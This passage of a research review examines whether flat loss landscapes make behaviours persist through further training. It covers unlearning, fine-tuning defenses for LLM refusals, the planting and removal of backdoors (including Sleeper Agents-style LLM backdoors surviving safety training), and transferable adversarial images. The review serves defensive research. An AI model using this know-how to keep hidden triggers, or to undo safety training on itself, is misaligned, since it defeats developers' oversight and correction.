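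SAM also helped two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text, and adding SAM lowered accuracy after the longer test from 64% to 47%. For representation misdirection (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal features, SAM lowered accuracy on the same test only from 64% to 59%. RMU changes just three of the 32 layers, while retraining can change all of them. Extending SAM's temporary move from those three layers to the first seven gave more protection.

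The gains were smaller for copyrighted text. Chongyu Fan and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark that measures how much of a text a model can still reproduce, on two 7-billion-weight models, one trained on Harry Potter books and the other on BBC news. Unlearning reduced the score for exact reproduction to zero in both. For the books, retraining brought it back to 67.5 with NPO alone and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 before unlearning. SAM helped only slightly on the news articles, where the score returned to 56.6 with NPO alone and 51.5 with SAM, compared with 58.3 originally.

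A larger ρ gave more protection against exact reproduction but damaged other knowledge. For the books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score after retraining from 58.4 to 53.0. The score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9. Some of the protection at large ρ may therefore come from the model being weaker overall.

Lower starting accuracy can't explain why SAM's model did better in the WMDP test, because the models started out equally accurate. But accuracy cannot fall much below guessing, so two models at 26% may still give the correct answer different probabilities. One might give it a probability slightly too low for it to be chosen, while the other gives it almost none and needs more retraining to recover. When Chongyu Fan and colleagues used adversarial prompts to draw out the lost knowledge, the smoothed models' predictions for the first few words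 differed more from the original model's than did those of the model trained with NPO alone, which is some sign that the smoothed models had unlearned more deeply. Matching the models by their loss on the unwanted text would be a better control than matching them by accuracy.

Their theoretical argument for low curvature also has a gap. For small ρ, SAM minimizes ℓ + ρ‖g‖, where ℓ is the forget loss and g is now its gradient. They argue that this drives Hv, the curvature term along the gradient direction v, toward zero. But if we ignore the loss on the material to be kept, the gradient of this objective is zero where g + ρHv = 0. There Hv = −g/ρ, so with ρ = 0.01, Hv can still be a hundred times as long as g.

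### Hallucinations and image classifiers

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on models that describe images, which often mention objects that are not in the picture. An existing method, EFUF, trains the models to make such descriptions less likely. The new method, SARE, adds SAM to the part of the loss that suppresses these descriptions. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, before and after two kinds of further training. The retraining column gives results for the largest amount of retraining data.

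| Model and method | Before further training | After retraining on hallucinated captions | After general LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

SARE started from a lower rate than EFUF in both models, which explains part of its advantage after retraining, but it also kept more of its improvement. Measured against the original rates of 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl, retraining undid 93% of EFUF's improvement and about 1% of SARE's on LLaVA, and 60% of EFUF's and 26% of SARE's on mPLUG-Owl.

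SARE's lower starting hallucination rate is still a confounder, because a model trained to hallucinate less may take longer to start hallucinating again whether or not its loss is flat. Stopping SARE's training once it reached EFUF's hallucination rate would make the comparison fairer.

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) made ResNet-50 image classifiers unlearn about 5% of their CIFAR-100 or ImageNet training images. They report that networks regained less accuracy on the forgotten images after retraining when the unlearning methods used SAM. Unlike the language model experiments, these applied SAM to the retained and forgotten images together, so the benefit may not come from a flatter loss on the forgotten images.

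Other results in the same work are evidence against a simple link between flatness and forgetting. With ordinary SGD, models often forgot the chosen images more thoroughly than with SAM, but SAM preserved more accuracy on the other images. Tang and Khanna proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, SAM's usual resistance to memorizing noise disappears on the examples to be forgotten.

They then designed Sharp MinMax, which deliberately makes the forget loss sharper. It divides the weights into two groups, using SAM on one to retain the remaining images and maximizing sharpness on the other to forget the chosen ones. They gave each method a single score combining forgetting, retention and test accuracy, relative to a network retrained without the forgotten images. On the ImageNet images the networks had memorized most strongly, Sharp MinMax scored about 87, compared with about 79 for gradient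 ascent.

Tang and Khanna report that this method also withstood retraining, and suggest that retraining mainly affected the weights in the sharp group. If so, a sharp forget loss does not always make unlearning fragile. But the experiment changed both the sharpness of the forget loss and where in the weights the forgetting took place, so it cannot show that sharpness itself was harmless.

In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) use curvature to choose which layer to change. They argue that this should make unlearning robust, but they did not run a retraining test.

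### Antibody and the harmful loss

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a model refusing harmful requests after a company fine-tunes it on customers' data, some of which may be harmful whether or not the customer intends it. The company controls both the safety training and the later fine-tuning, and Antibody changes both.

During safety training, Antibody adds a penalty on the amount by which a small step could lower the harmful loss. The strength of the penalty varies. If a is the gradient of the ordinary safety loss and s is the gradient of the penalty, its weight at each step is

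max(0, ξ − aᵀs/‖s‖²)

with ξ set to 5. The weight falls when ordinary safety training is already making the harmful loss flatter. Booster, an earlier defense, uses the same update with a constant weight, though its inventors arrived at it by simulating harmful fine-tuning.

Antibody also weights examples during fine-tuning. It compares the probability the model gives to each example's answer with the probability the model gives to a generic refusal, and it gives less weight to examples whose answers are unlikely by comparison. To keep this comparison reliable, safety training also teaches the model to refuse after a small simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

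The main comparison included Booster and two other defenses, Vaccine and Lisa. Vaccine makes the model's internal features more resistant to disturbance, and Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. The four datasets covered mathematics, movie reviews, news and general instructions.

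| Method | Harmful responses, mathematics | Harmful responses, average of four datasets | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 33.6% | 10.9% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 7.0% | 15.1% |

Antibody also gave the lowest rates of harmful responses on the mathematics data for Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Its weakest result was on general instructions, where Llama-2 responded harmfully to 24.2% of requests, compared with 11.4% under Lisa. Booster combined with Lisa performed similarly to Antibody on Llama-2 and better on Gemma-2, averaged over the other three datasets.

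When the customer's data contained nothing harmful, all five methods ended with harmful response rates between about 1% and 2%, so a lower starting rate does not explain the difference on mathematics. The mathematics test also provides little evidence about how well the methods protect a model during harmless fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning did almost no damage even to the unprotected model.

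Nguyen and colleagues then added the parts of Antibody one at a time. Flattening the harmful loss reduced harmful responses on the mathematics test from 23.9% to 13.0%. Reweighting the examples reduced the rate to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training reduced it to 1.2%. Flattening supplied about half of the reduction, although its share might have been different if they had added the parts in another order. Much of the rest came from reweighting, which makes the model learn less from harmful examples and does not require a flat loss.

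It is unclear whether the variable penalty improves on Booster's constant one. On the mathematics test, Antibody's flattening alone left 13.0% of responses harmful, compared with 9.1% for Booster. But in a separate comparison, giving Booster the variable weight reduced harmful responses from 15.9% to 9.0% after fine-tuning on news.

Booster gives a better view of flattening on its own, because it does nothing during fine-tuning. Its protection faded quickly with more training.

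| Number of fine-tuning examples | Harmful responses with Booster |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,500 | 31.8% |
| 2,000 | 39.5% |
| 2,500 | 44.5% |

The proportion of harmful examples stayed the same, but larger datasets meant more updates and more harmful data. The initially small slope evidently grew during training. The slow start and later collapse resemble the pattern the fourth-power law predicts, although these runs do not test the law's assumptions.

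The protection also depended on how many harmful examples the company had for safety training. With 1,000 examples instead of about 5,000, Booster left 43.5% of responses harmful on the mathematics test. The loss may have become flat only for the examples used in training. Antibody did better, at 8.4%, but it too failed when the fine-tuning learning rate was high.

### Flattening ordinary fine-tuning

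Guo and colleagues used adaptive SAM (ASAM), which scales the temporary move to the size of each weight, to flatten the loss on Alpaca's ordinary instructions while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared ASAM with LoRA and with plain fine-tuning of all the weights. Some starting models had received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with after fine-tuning.

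| Starting model | Plain, 100 examples | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Plain, 5,000 examples | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
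| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 52.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

Averaged over the six models, ASAM lowered harmful compliance by 28 percentage points with 100 examples and by 11 points with 5,000. Most of this drop in benefit came from Qwen, where the benefit fell from 43 points to 13. In Llama, the benefit was small at both dataset sizes, at 13 and 9 points. LoRA's average benefit also fell, from 63 points to 36, but LoRA beat ASAM in every comparison.

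Guo and colleagues explain both results in terms of sharpness near the model's output. They suggest that ASAM and LoRA limit this sharpness at first, but that the accumulated changes from a larger dataset eventually overwhelm the protection. Smaller updates could explain LoRA's success just as well, since LoRA restricts the changes that fine-tuning can make and has no term that rewards flatness.

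General knowledge scores support that alternative. The Llama model with 10,000 safety examples scored 63% on MMLU before fine-tuning. After 100 ordinary examples, it scored 47% with plain fine-tuning, 53% with ASAM and 65% with LoRA. LoRA preserved other abilities as well as refusals, which suggests it changed the model less overall.

Plain fine-tuning reduced the MMLU score to 28% after 5,000 examples, little better than guessing. ASAM and LoRA were therefore compared with an unusually destructive baseline. Plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would have been a useful comparison, since lower rates reduced forgetting in several earlier experiments.

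The training settings also differed. ASAM used half the batch size of plain fine-tuning and so made twice as many updates, which could have hidden some of its benefit. LoRA used larger batches and a higher learning rate. We cannot compare the methods at equal amounts of learning without knowing how far each run moved the weights or what loss it reached on the new task.

Restoring refusals after fine-tuning may be easier than preserving them during it. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples was enough to reduce harmful compliance to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. This only helps if whoever fine-tunes the model wants it to be safe.

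### Did measured flatness track persistence?

None of these studies reports a sharpness value for every method it compares. Chongyu Fan and colleagues came closest in their work on hazardous knowledge, where they plotted the loss on the unwanted text along two random directions. The landscape around the unlearned weights was sharp with NPO alone and visibly smoother with each of the five smoothing methods. The landscapes looked much the same on the material the models were supposed to keep. This supports measuring flatness separately for each behavior.

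But the plots don't explain why some smoothing methods worked better than others. All five looked smoother than NPO alone, yet accuracy after the longer retraining test ranged from 41% to 58%. Random directions are also a poor guide to retraining, as the work on safety basins showed.

Fang and colleagues treated the return of hallucinations after further training as a sign of sharpness, because they considered measuring sharpness directly to require too much computation for models with 7 billion weights. This makes the argument circular, since sharpness was supposed to explain why the hallucinations returned. A noise test would have been feasible, as Chen and colleagues ran such tests on language models of similar size.

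Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradient on individual examples just before fine-tuning. After Antibody's safety training, the gradient on harmful examples was smaller than after ordinary safety training, and smaller than the gradient on harmless examples. This confirms that the method reduced the slope as designed, but the gradient doesn't measure curvature. They did not report the same measurement for Vaccine or Booster, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller slope predicts which defense lasts longest.

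Guo and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on refusals, but not for the ASAM or LoRA runs. The hundredfold flattening from extra safety training gave Llama only modest protection against training on 100 ordinary examples. The Qwen model trained on 10,000 safety examples did slightly worse than the released one. A model with a very flat loss on refusals could therefore still stop refusing in most cases.

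The six versions of NPO are a good starting point for a direct test because they began with almost the same accuracy. Researchers could match them by their loss on the unwanted text, then measure the slope and curvature of that loss along the first few retraining updates, as well as how far retraining moved each model. If flatness is responsible, the flatter versions should recover less even when all the models have moved the same distance.

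## Backdoors that survive or yield to further training

A backdoor is a useful test of persistence because clean data never activates it, so the loss from fine-tuning on clean data neither reinforces nor corrects it. In a typical experiment, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images and labels them as a class of their choice. The network learns to classify ordinary images correctly but assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to that class.

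Backdoors are a cleaner test than refusals of whether flatness predicts persistence. Ordinary instruction data trains a model to comply with requests, so it may weaken refusals directly, but it changes a backdoor only as a side effect. The quadratic forgetting formula should therefore apply to the backdoor, with the loss computed on triggered inputs and the attacker's labels. Flatness in that loss should protect the backdoor just as it would protect a behavior that developers want to keep.

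### The sharpness of backdoored networks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the sharpness of image networks after a range of published attacks in *BackdoorBench*. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then used 1,024 images to estimate the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, separately for clean and triggered data. The loss on clean images was relatively flat for most attacks, but the loss on triggered images varied more. It was even flatter than the clean loss for several attacks that use the same trigger on every image, and it could be very sharp for attacks that adapt the trigger to each image.

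Another experiment helps test whether the flatter backdoors last longer. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of network, the same dataset and the same share of poisoned images. They fine-tuned each network on a clean sample equal to 5% of the training set. The table combines both sets of results for the seven attacks that can be compared.

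| Attack | Loss on triggered images | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LF | Flatter than on clean images | 93.9% |
| TrojanNN | Flatter than on clean images | 35.5% |
| SIG | Flatter than on clean images | 5.7% |
| SSBA | Sharp | 90.0% |
| Input-Aware | Sharp | 65.9% |
| BadNets | Sharp | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Sharp | 1.3% |

Average attack success was 45% for the flat group and 40% for the sharp group, and both groups included backdoors that survived almost intact and others that nearly vanished. This is only a rough test, since the two teams may have trained their networks separately. Survival also varied erratically with the amount of fine-tuning data. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set, the TrojanNN backdoor's success rate was 99.7%, 35.5% and 99.6%, respectively. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the overall curvature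 of a backdoor's loss predicts its survival.

Wu and colleagues also measured sharpness after four defenses and found that the landscapes generally became sharper. But they warn that a Hessian computed on triggered images "makes no sense" for a defended network, because the network is no longer at a minimum for those images, so the loss's slope matters as well as its curvature. Forecasting a backdoor's survival from curvature therefore requires measuring the curvature before the defense, while the backdoor still works.

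### Are backdoored networks sharper than clean ones?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, compared backdoored networks with an unpoisoned one. After about 100 passes through the data, the largest eigenvalue was much higher in the backdoored networks. The researchers suggest that a network reaches a sharper minimum when it has to learn both a clean and a poisoned data distribution.

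This does not necessarily contradict the relatively flat clean loss in BackdoorBench, since a loss can be fairly flat and still be sharper than an unpoisoned network's. The two teams may also have measured different losses. Karim and colleagues describe their result as sharpness with respect to clean data, yet they define the loss over the training samples, which include poisoned images when the network is backdoored. Their theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements because it shows only that poisoning raises an upper limit on the curvature, which does not imply that the curvature itself is higher.

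Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, looked for signs of faulty training in pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy. They measured the size of the gradient over the whole clean training set, scaling each entry by the size of its weight. This scaled gradient was 1.7 times as large in a backdoored VGG-16 as in a clean one, but only 1.03 times as large in a backdoored ResNet-18.

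Their new measure, which they call directional sharpness, is how much the squared gradient size, relative to the loss, fluctuates from step to step over ten SAM steps on small batches. Despite its name, it does not measure curvature along a chosen direction. The backdoored VGG-16 scored 16 times as high as its clean counterpart, and the backdoored ResNet-18 scored 4 times as high.

Small batches help because the gradients of individual examples can cancel out over the full dataset. If each gradient has length 1 and they cancel completely, the gradient of a random batch of 16 still has a typical length of about 0.25. However, training on wrong labels also raised the score, almost sixfold when a tenth of the labels were wrong, so a high score does not identify a backdoor. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the score predicts how long a backdoor lasts.

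### Removing backdoors with SAM

Zhu and colleagues proposed FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a backdoored network on clean images with an adaptive version of SAM. The table compares FT-SAM with ordinary fine-tuning, with results averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

| Dataset and share used for fine-tuning | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, SAM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SAM |
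|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 38.8% | 2.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 48.3% | 2.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked well against some attacks and hardly at all against others, while SAM worked against all of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that a backdoored network already fits the clean images, so the gradients are tiny and the weights barely move. In one of their examples, ordinary fine-tuning reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

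One study found that the neurons that react most strongly to a backdoor's trigger tend to have large weights. Adaptive SAM perturbs those weights most, and in the study's tests it produced larger gradients in those neurons and shrank their weights. This explanation depends on the size of the weights, not on measured flatness. SAM may also work partly by moving the network farther from its starting weights, so ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate would be a useful comparison.

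When Karim and colleagues retested FT-SAM, it still removed backdoors well but reduced accuracy more than in earlier tests. Across four image datasets, it lowered attack success by 94 to 96 percentage points and accuracy by 3.6 to 5.9 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found a slight gain. SAM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also depended on the task. It was small for networks that label several objects in one image, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced attack success from about 86% to 17–19% and SAM reduced it to 14–18%.

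Karim and colleagues' method, FIP, flattens the clean loss more directly by penalizing the Fisher trace, which they compute from the true labels instead of the network's own outputs. A second penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. On the four image datasets, FIP lowered attack success by 95 to 98 points and accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.1 points. FIP and SAM flatten the loss in different ways, so the success of both is some evidence that flattening the clean loss removes backdoors.

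### Why flattening removes what flatness protects

A backdoor should be more likely to survive fine-tuning if its own loss, on triggered inputs, is already flat before fine-tuning starts. This is compatible with SAM helping to remove backdoors, because FT-SAM flattens the loss on clean inputs, after the network has learned the backdoor.

A network with two weights, x and y, can show both effects. Let the clean loss be ½(1 + y²)x² and the backdoor loss be ½b(y − 3)², where b is the curvature of the backdoor loss. At x = 0 and y = 3, both losses are zero. The gradient of the clean loss is also zero there, so ordinary fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor in place.

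The clean loss is zero wherever x = 0, but its curvature along x is 1 + y², which is 10 at y = 3 and only 1 at y = 0. SAM computes its gradient a short distance up the side of this valley, where the loss falls as y moves toward 0, though it needs a little noise in x to get started. If SAM takes y all the way to 0, the backdoor loss rises to 4.5b, where b is the backdoor's curvature. The loss is then 4.5 for a backdoor with b = 1, which is probably enough to destroy it, but only 0.045 for one with b = 0.01.

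The example assumes that the backdoor sits where the clean loss is sharp, as measurements by Karim and colleagues suggest. A backdoor at y = 0 would survive, because SAM could not move the weights anywhere flatter. A 2024 study found that backdoors placed in flatter regions were harder to remove by fine-tuning.

A clean loss that is already flat can also protect a backdoor by weakening the updates that might disturb it. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. If the honest participants' loss is flat, their gradients are small and do little to counter a malicious participant's update. The paper's argument is about planting a backdoor, but the same weak gradients would also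 do little to remove one later.

Wang and colleagues' defense compares the signs of the participants' gradients, which do not depend on the gradients' size. It discards the parts of an update where too few participants agree on the sign, and also removes extreme values. Compared with ordinary averaging, the defense lowered attack success by 61.6% on average and accuracy by 1.2%.

BackdoorBench contains evidence that weak gradients also matter outside federated learning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two networks that had the same type of backdoor but were trained on different shares of poisoned data. Before fine-tuning, one classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly and the other 92%. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in the second network. Wu and colleagues suggest that this network's weights changed more because it fit the clean images less well.

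### Does the removal last?

A backdoor can return even after cleaning has lowered its attack success rate. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained cleaned image networks on data that included a few triggered images. The backdoor quickly returned after every practical defense they tested, including FT-SAM. For two leading methods, attack success recovered by an average of 82% and 85%. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn it from the same short training, so the cleaned networks must have kept some trace of it. Unlearned knowledge returned in much the same way in the experiments on hazardous material.

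One cleaning method did have a lasting effect, but it had the unrealistic advantage of using the attacker's real trigger. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images that contained the trigger but had the correct labels. In a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training images poisoned, attack success was 1.3% after cleaning and 2.2% after retraining.

They looked for the reason along the straight line between the weights of each backdoored network and those of its cleaned version. For networks cleaned with the ordinary defenses, attack success had already recovered by more than 20 percentage points on the backdoored half of the line. For networks cleaned with the exact trigger, it stayed low until the backdoored network's share of the mixture exceeded 80%. The ordinary defenses had moved the weights only just outside the region where the backdoor works.

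The third relevant loss is the loss on triggered images with their correct labels. For a backdoor to stay removed, this loss must stay low when the weights move back toward the backdoored network. FT-SAM flattens only the loss on clean images, so it does not directly train for this.

Min and colleagues' defense, path-aware minimization, works like SAM, except that it temporarily moves the weights toward the backdoored network instead of in the direction that increases the loss. Because a defender does not know the real trigger, the method uses an approximation reconstructed from the network. After retraining, average attack success was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and network. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

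*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which presents a more recent defense for models made by merging several others, also examines this direction. It measures curvature along the line from the backdoored model to the repaired one to check whether training has smoothed the landscape between them.

### Backdoors in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors in language models could survive safety training. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that two standard backdoors mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, while one designed to persist remained.

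No one appears to have measured the flatness of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The closest result comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained small GPT-2-style models on number sequences. A model with a backdoor scored 19 times as high on their fluctuation measure as a clean one, though its accuracy was only half a percentage point lower. But a model that had memorized random errors in its training data also scored 12 times as high as a clean one. The scores were measured on clean data, so they do not show how flat the backdoor's own loss was.

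Researchers who know the trigger could probably measure that loss in a larger model, since Kalra and colleagues made a similar measurement on OLMo-2 7B. They could compute the first updates of safety training, move a backdoored model along them, and record how quickly its loss on triggered prompts rises. Repeating this for several backdoors with the same initial success rate would test whether those with flatter losses in that direction survive longer.

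## Adversarial inputs that transfer between models

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Some adversarial inputs also fool networks that the attacker never had access to, which researchers call adversarial transfer. The attacker prepares the input on one network, the surrogate model, to fool another, the target model.

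The argument for flatness starts with an attacker who does not know the target's weights. An input that still fools the surrogate after the surrogate's weights move in many directions is more likely to fool a network that someone else trained, because an input that works only at the surrogate's exact weights probably exploits details that the target lacks. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since two separately trained networks usually lie much farther apart in weight space than the distances researchers test.

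### Flatness in weight space and in input space

So far, flatness has meant how little the loss changes when the weights change. Research on adversarial inputs also uses flatness in input space, which means how little the loss changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. The two are easy to confuse, especially since input-space flatness has different implications for ordinary and adversarial images.

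| What changes | Where the loss is flat | What flatness might predict |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's weights | Around the trained weights, on ordinary images | Whether the network is a good surrogate |
| The image | Around an ordinary image, where the loss is low | Whether the network is hard to fool |
| The image | Around an adversarial image, where the loss is high | Whether that image will fool other networks |

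A network's first layer connects the two spaces, much as Petzka and colleagues connected features with the weights of a later layer. If the first layer multiplies an image x by a weight matrix W, and the attacker changes the image by δ, then

W(x + δ) = (W + E)x, where E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

Changing the image by δ therefore has the same effect on the loss as changing the first layer's weights by E, which has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If the loss on this image is flat when the weights move along E, it is also flat when the image moves along δ.

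But the matrix E depends on the image, while most flatness measurements average over many images. E is also a single direction in a very large weight space, so the loss can have low average sharpness and still be steep in that direction. Flatness in weight space therefore makes flatness in input space more plausible but does not guarantee it.

A flat network can be a useful surrogate even if, as the equivalence suggests, it resists small changes to its input and so should be harder to fool. Attackers usually make changes large enough to overcome this resistance, and a change that does so may exploit a weakness that many networks share. The benefit of flatness is limited, though, because a completely flat loss has no gradient for an attacker to follow, as Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) point out in *LGV*.

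### Surrogates collected around a trained network

Gubri and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, trained it for several more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, and saved its weights four times per epoch. They then made adversarial versions of 2,000 images and tested them on eight target networks, all of which classified the original images correctly. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that a target misclassified.

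The table compares the original network, a single network made by averaging the saved weights, and the collection of saved networks. The sharpness figures for the collection are averages over its individual networks.

| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Inception v3 | Average success on eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 | 45.3% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
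| Network with averaged weights | 30 | 1,837 | 84.9% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| Collection of saved networks | 168 | 4,295 | 95.4% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

The averaged network was more than twice as successful as the original and much flatter, as measured by both the Hessian and a noise test. In the noise test, moving the weights a distance of 100 in random directions raised the loss on ordinary images by 6.67 for the original network and by 0.40 for the averaged one.

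But the collection was the most successful surrogate, even though its members were sharper than the averaged network. The saved networks transferred less well when used one at a time, despite being over three times as flat as the original, so much of the collection's advantage must have come from the differences between its members.

The directions of those differences mattered too. Adding random noise to the averaged network raised its average success only from 50.3% to 55.8%. Gubri and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a separately trained network and added the differences among its saved weights to the first averaged network. This beat random noise by 8.6 percentage points on average. Training apparently found useful directions that random noise missed, much as fine-tuning finds sharp ones.

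Gubri and colleagues explain the role of flatness by supposing that the target's loss, as a function of the image, has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An image at a broad peak of the surrogate's loss would then still give the target a high loss. For example, the surrogate's loss near an adversarial image might be 5 − ½az², where z is the distance from the peak and a is the curvature. If the target's peak is 0.2 away, an image at the surrogate's peak gives the target a loss of 4.8 when the peak is broad (a = 10), but only 1 when it is narrow (a = 200).

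Their plots support this picture. They measured the losses of the surrogates and targets on a plane through each ordinary image and two adversarial versions of it, then averaged the results over 500 images. The ResNet-50 target's loss looked like a shifted copy of the collection's loss. Adversarial images made with the collection lay on a broad plateau, while those made with the original network lay on a narrow peak. In this experiment, flatter weights went with adversarial inputs in flatter regions of the loss.

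### Transfer peaks after the learning rate falls

Earlier researchers had found that adversarial images transfer better when they are made using a network whose training stopped early. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) examined whether sharpness could explain this. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 100, and tested adversarial images from each epoch on ten target models. For every target, the success rate peaked between epochs 51 and 55. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, both measures of sharpness, dropped abruptly when the learning rate fell, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

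To check the timing, they trained five more surrogates with a single cut in the learning rate, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked soon after each cut, although the peak at epoch 25 was smaller. A surrogate trained at a constant learning rate had no peak. The cut therefore caused the peak, but lower sharpness may not be the reason. Cutting the learning rate also lets the network fit its training data more closely, which makes it more confident, and higher confidence alone lowers measured curvature.

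Batch size may explain why sharpness dropped here, whereas at the edge of stability a lower learning rate allows it to rise. Cohen and colleagues used the full dataset at every step, while Gubri and colleagues used small batches. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the network bounces between the walls of a valley until a lower learning rate lets it descend. The slow rise in sharpness after the drop is consistent with what Cohen and colleagues found.

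They also tested an older explanation, that networks learn robust features before brittle ones, so stopping early leaves features that more networks share. Transfer rose and fell similarly for surrogates trained mostly on robust features and those trained mostly on brittle ones. This is evidence against the older explanation, but it does not directly support the flatness explanation.

The pattern was less general on ImageNet. Transfer to eight of the ten targets peaked after one of the cuts, but transfer to two vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images, leveled off at a low rate.

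### Surrogates trained with SAM

Gubri and colleagues then trained surrogates with SAM. At the usual radius of ρ = 0.05, SAM raised average success on CIFAR-10 from 56.6% to 77.3%. A radius of 0.3, unusually large for SAM, worked even better. The next table gives the average success of ResNet-50 surrogates on ten targets when each pixel value could change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
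|---|---|---|
| SGD, full training | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| SGD, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Weight averaging | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Training on slightly adversarial images | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Better accuracy does not explain SAM's advantage in transfer. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 improved transfer but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 70.3% to 67.9%, below SGD's 69.8%. Regularization in general does not explain the advantage either, because stronger weight decay made transfer worse.

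The table compares training methods rather than measured sharpness, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM can make image networks sharper. Training on slightly adversarial images also matched SAM on ImageNet without targeting flatness. Gubri and colleagues cite *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) and suggest that this training implicitly flattens the surrogate. It could also work by teaching the surrogate features that more networks share.

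### A bound for flat inputs and diverse surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derived a bound on how badly an adversarial input can do against unknown targets. The flatness in their bound is in input space. Let F(x′) measure how badly the adversarial image x′ does, on average, against the surrogates, so that a low value means a successful attack. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

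failure on targets ≤ F(x′) + [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of F(x′ + ε) − F(x′)] + D/c₁ + c₂r + sampling error

Here ε is a further change to the image, and the bracketed term is the sharpness. D measures how differently the surrogates and the targets respond to inputs that fool the surrogates. The number r is an upper limit on failure against the surrogates, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that balance D against r.

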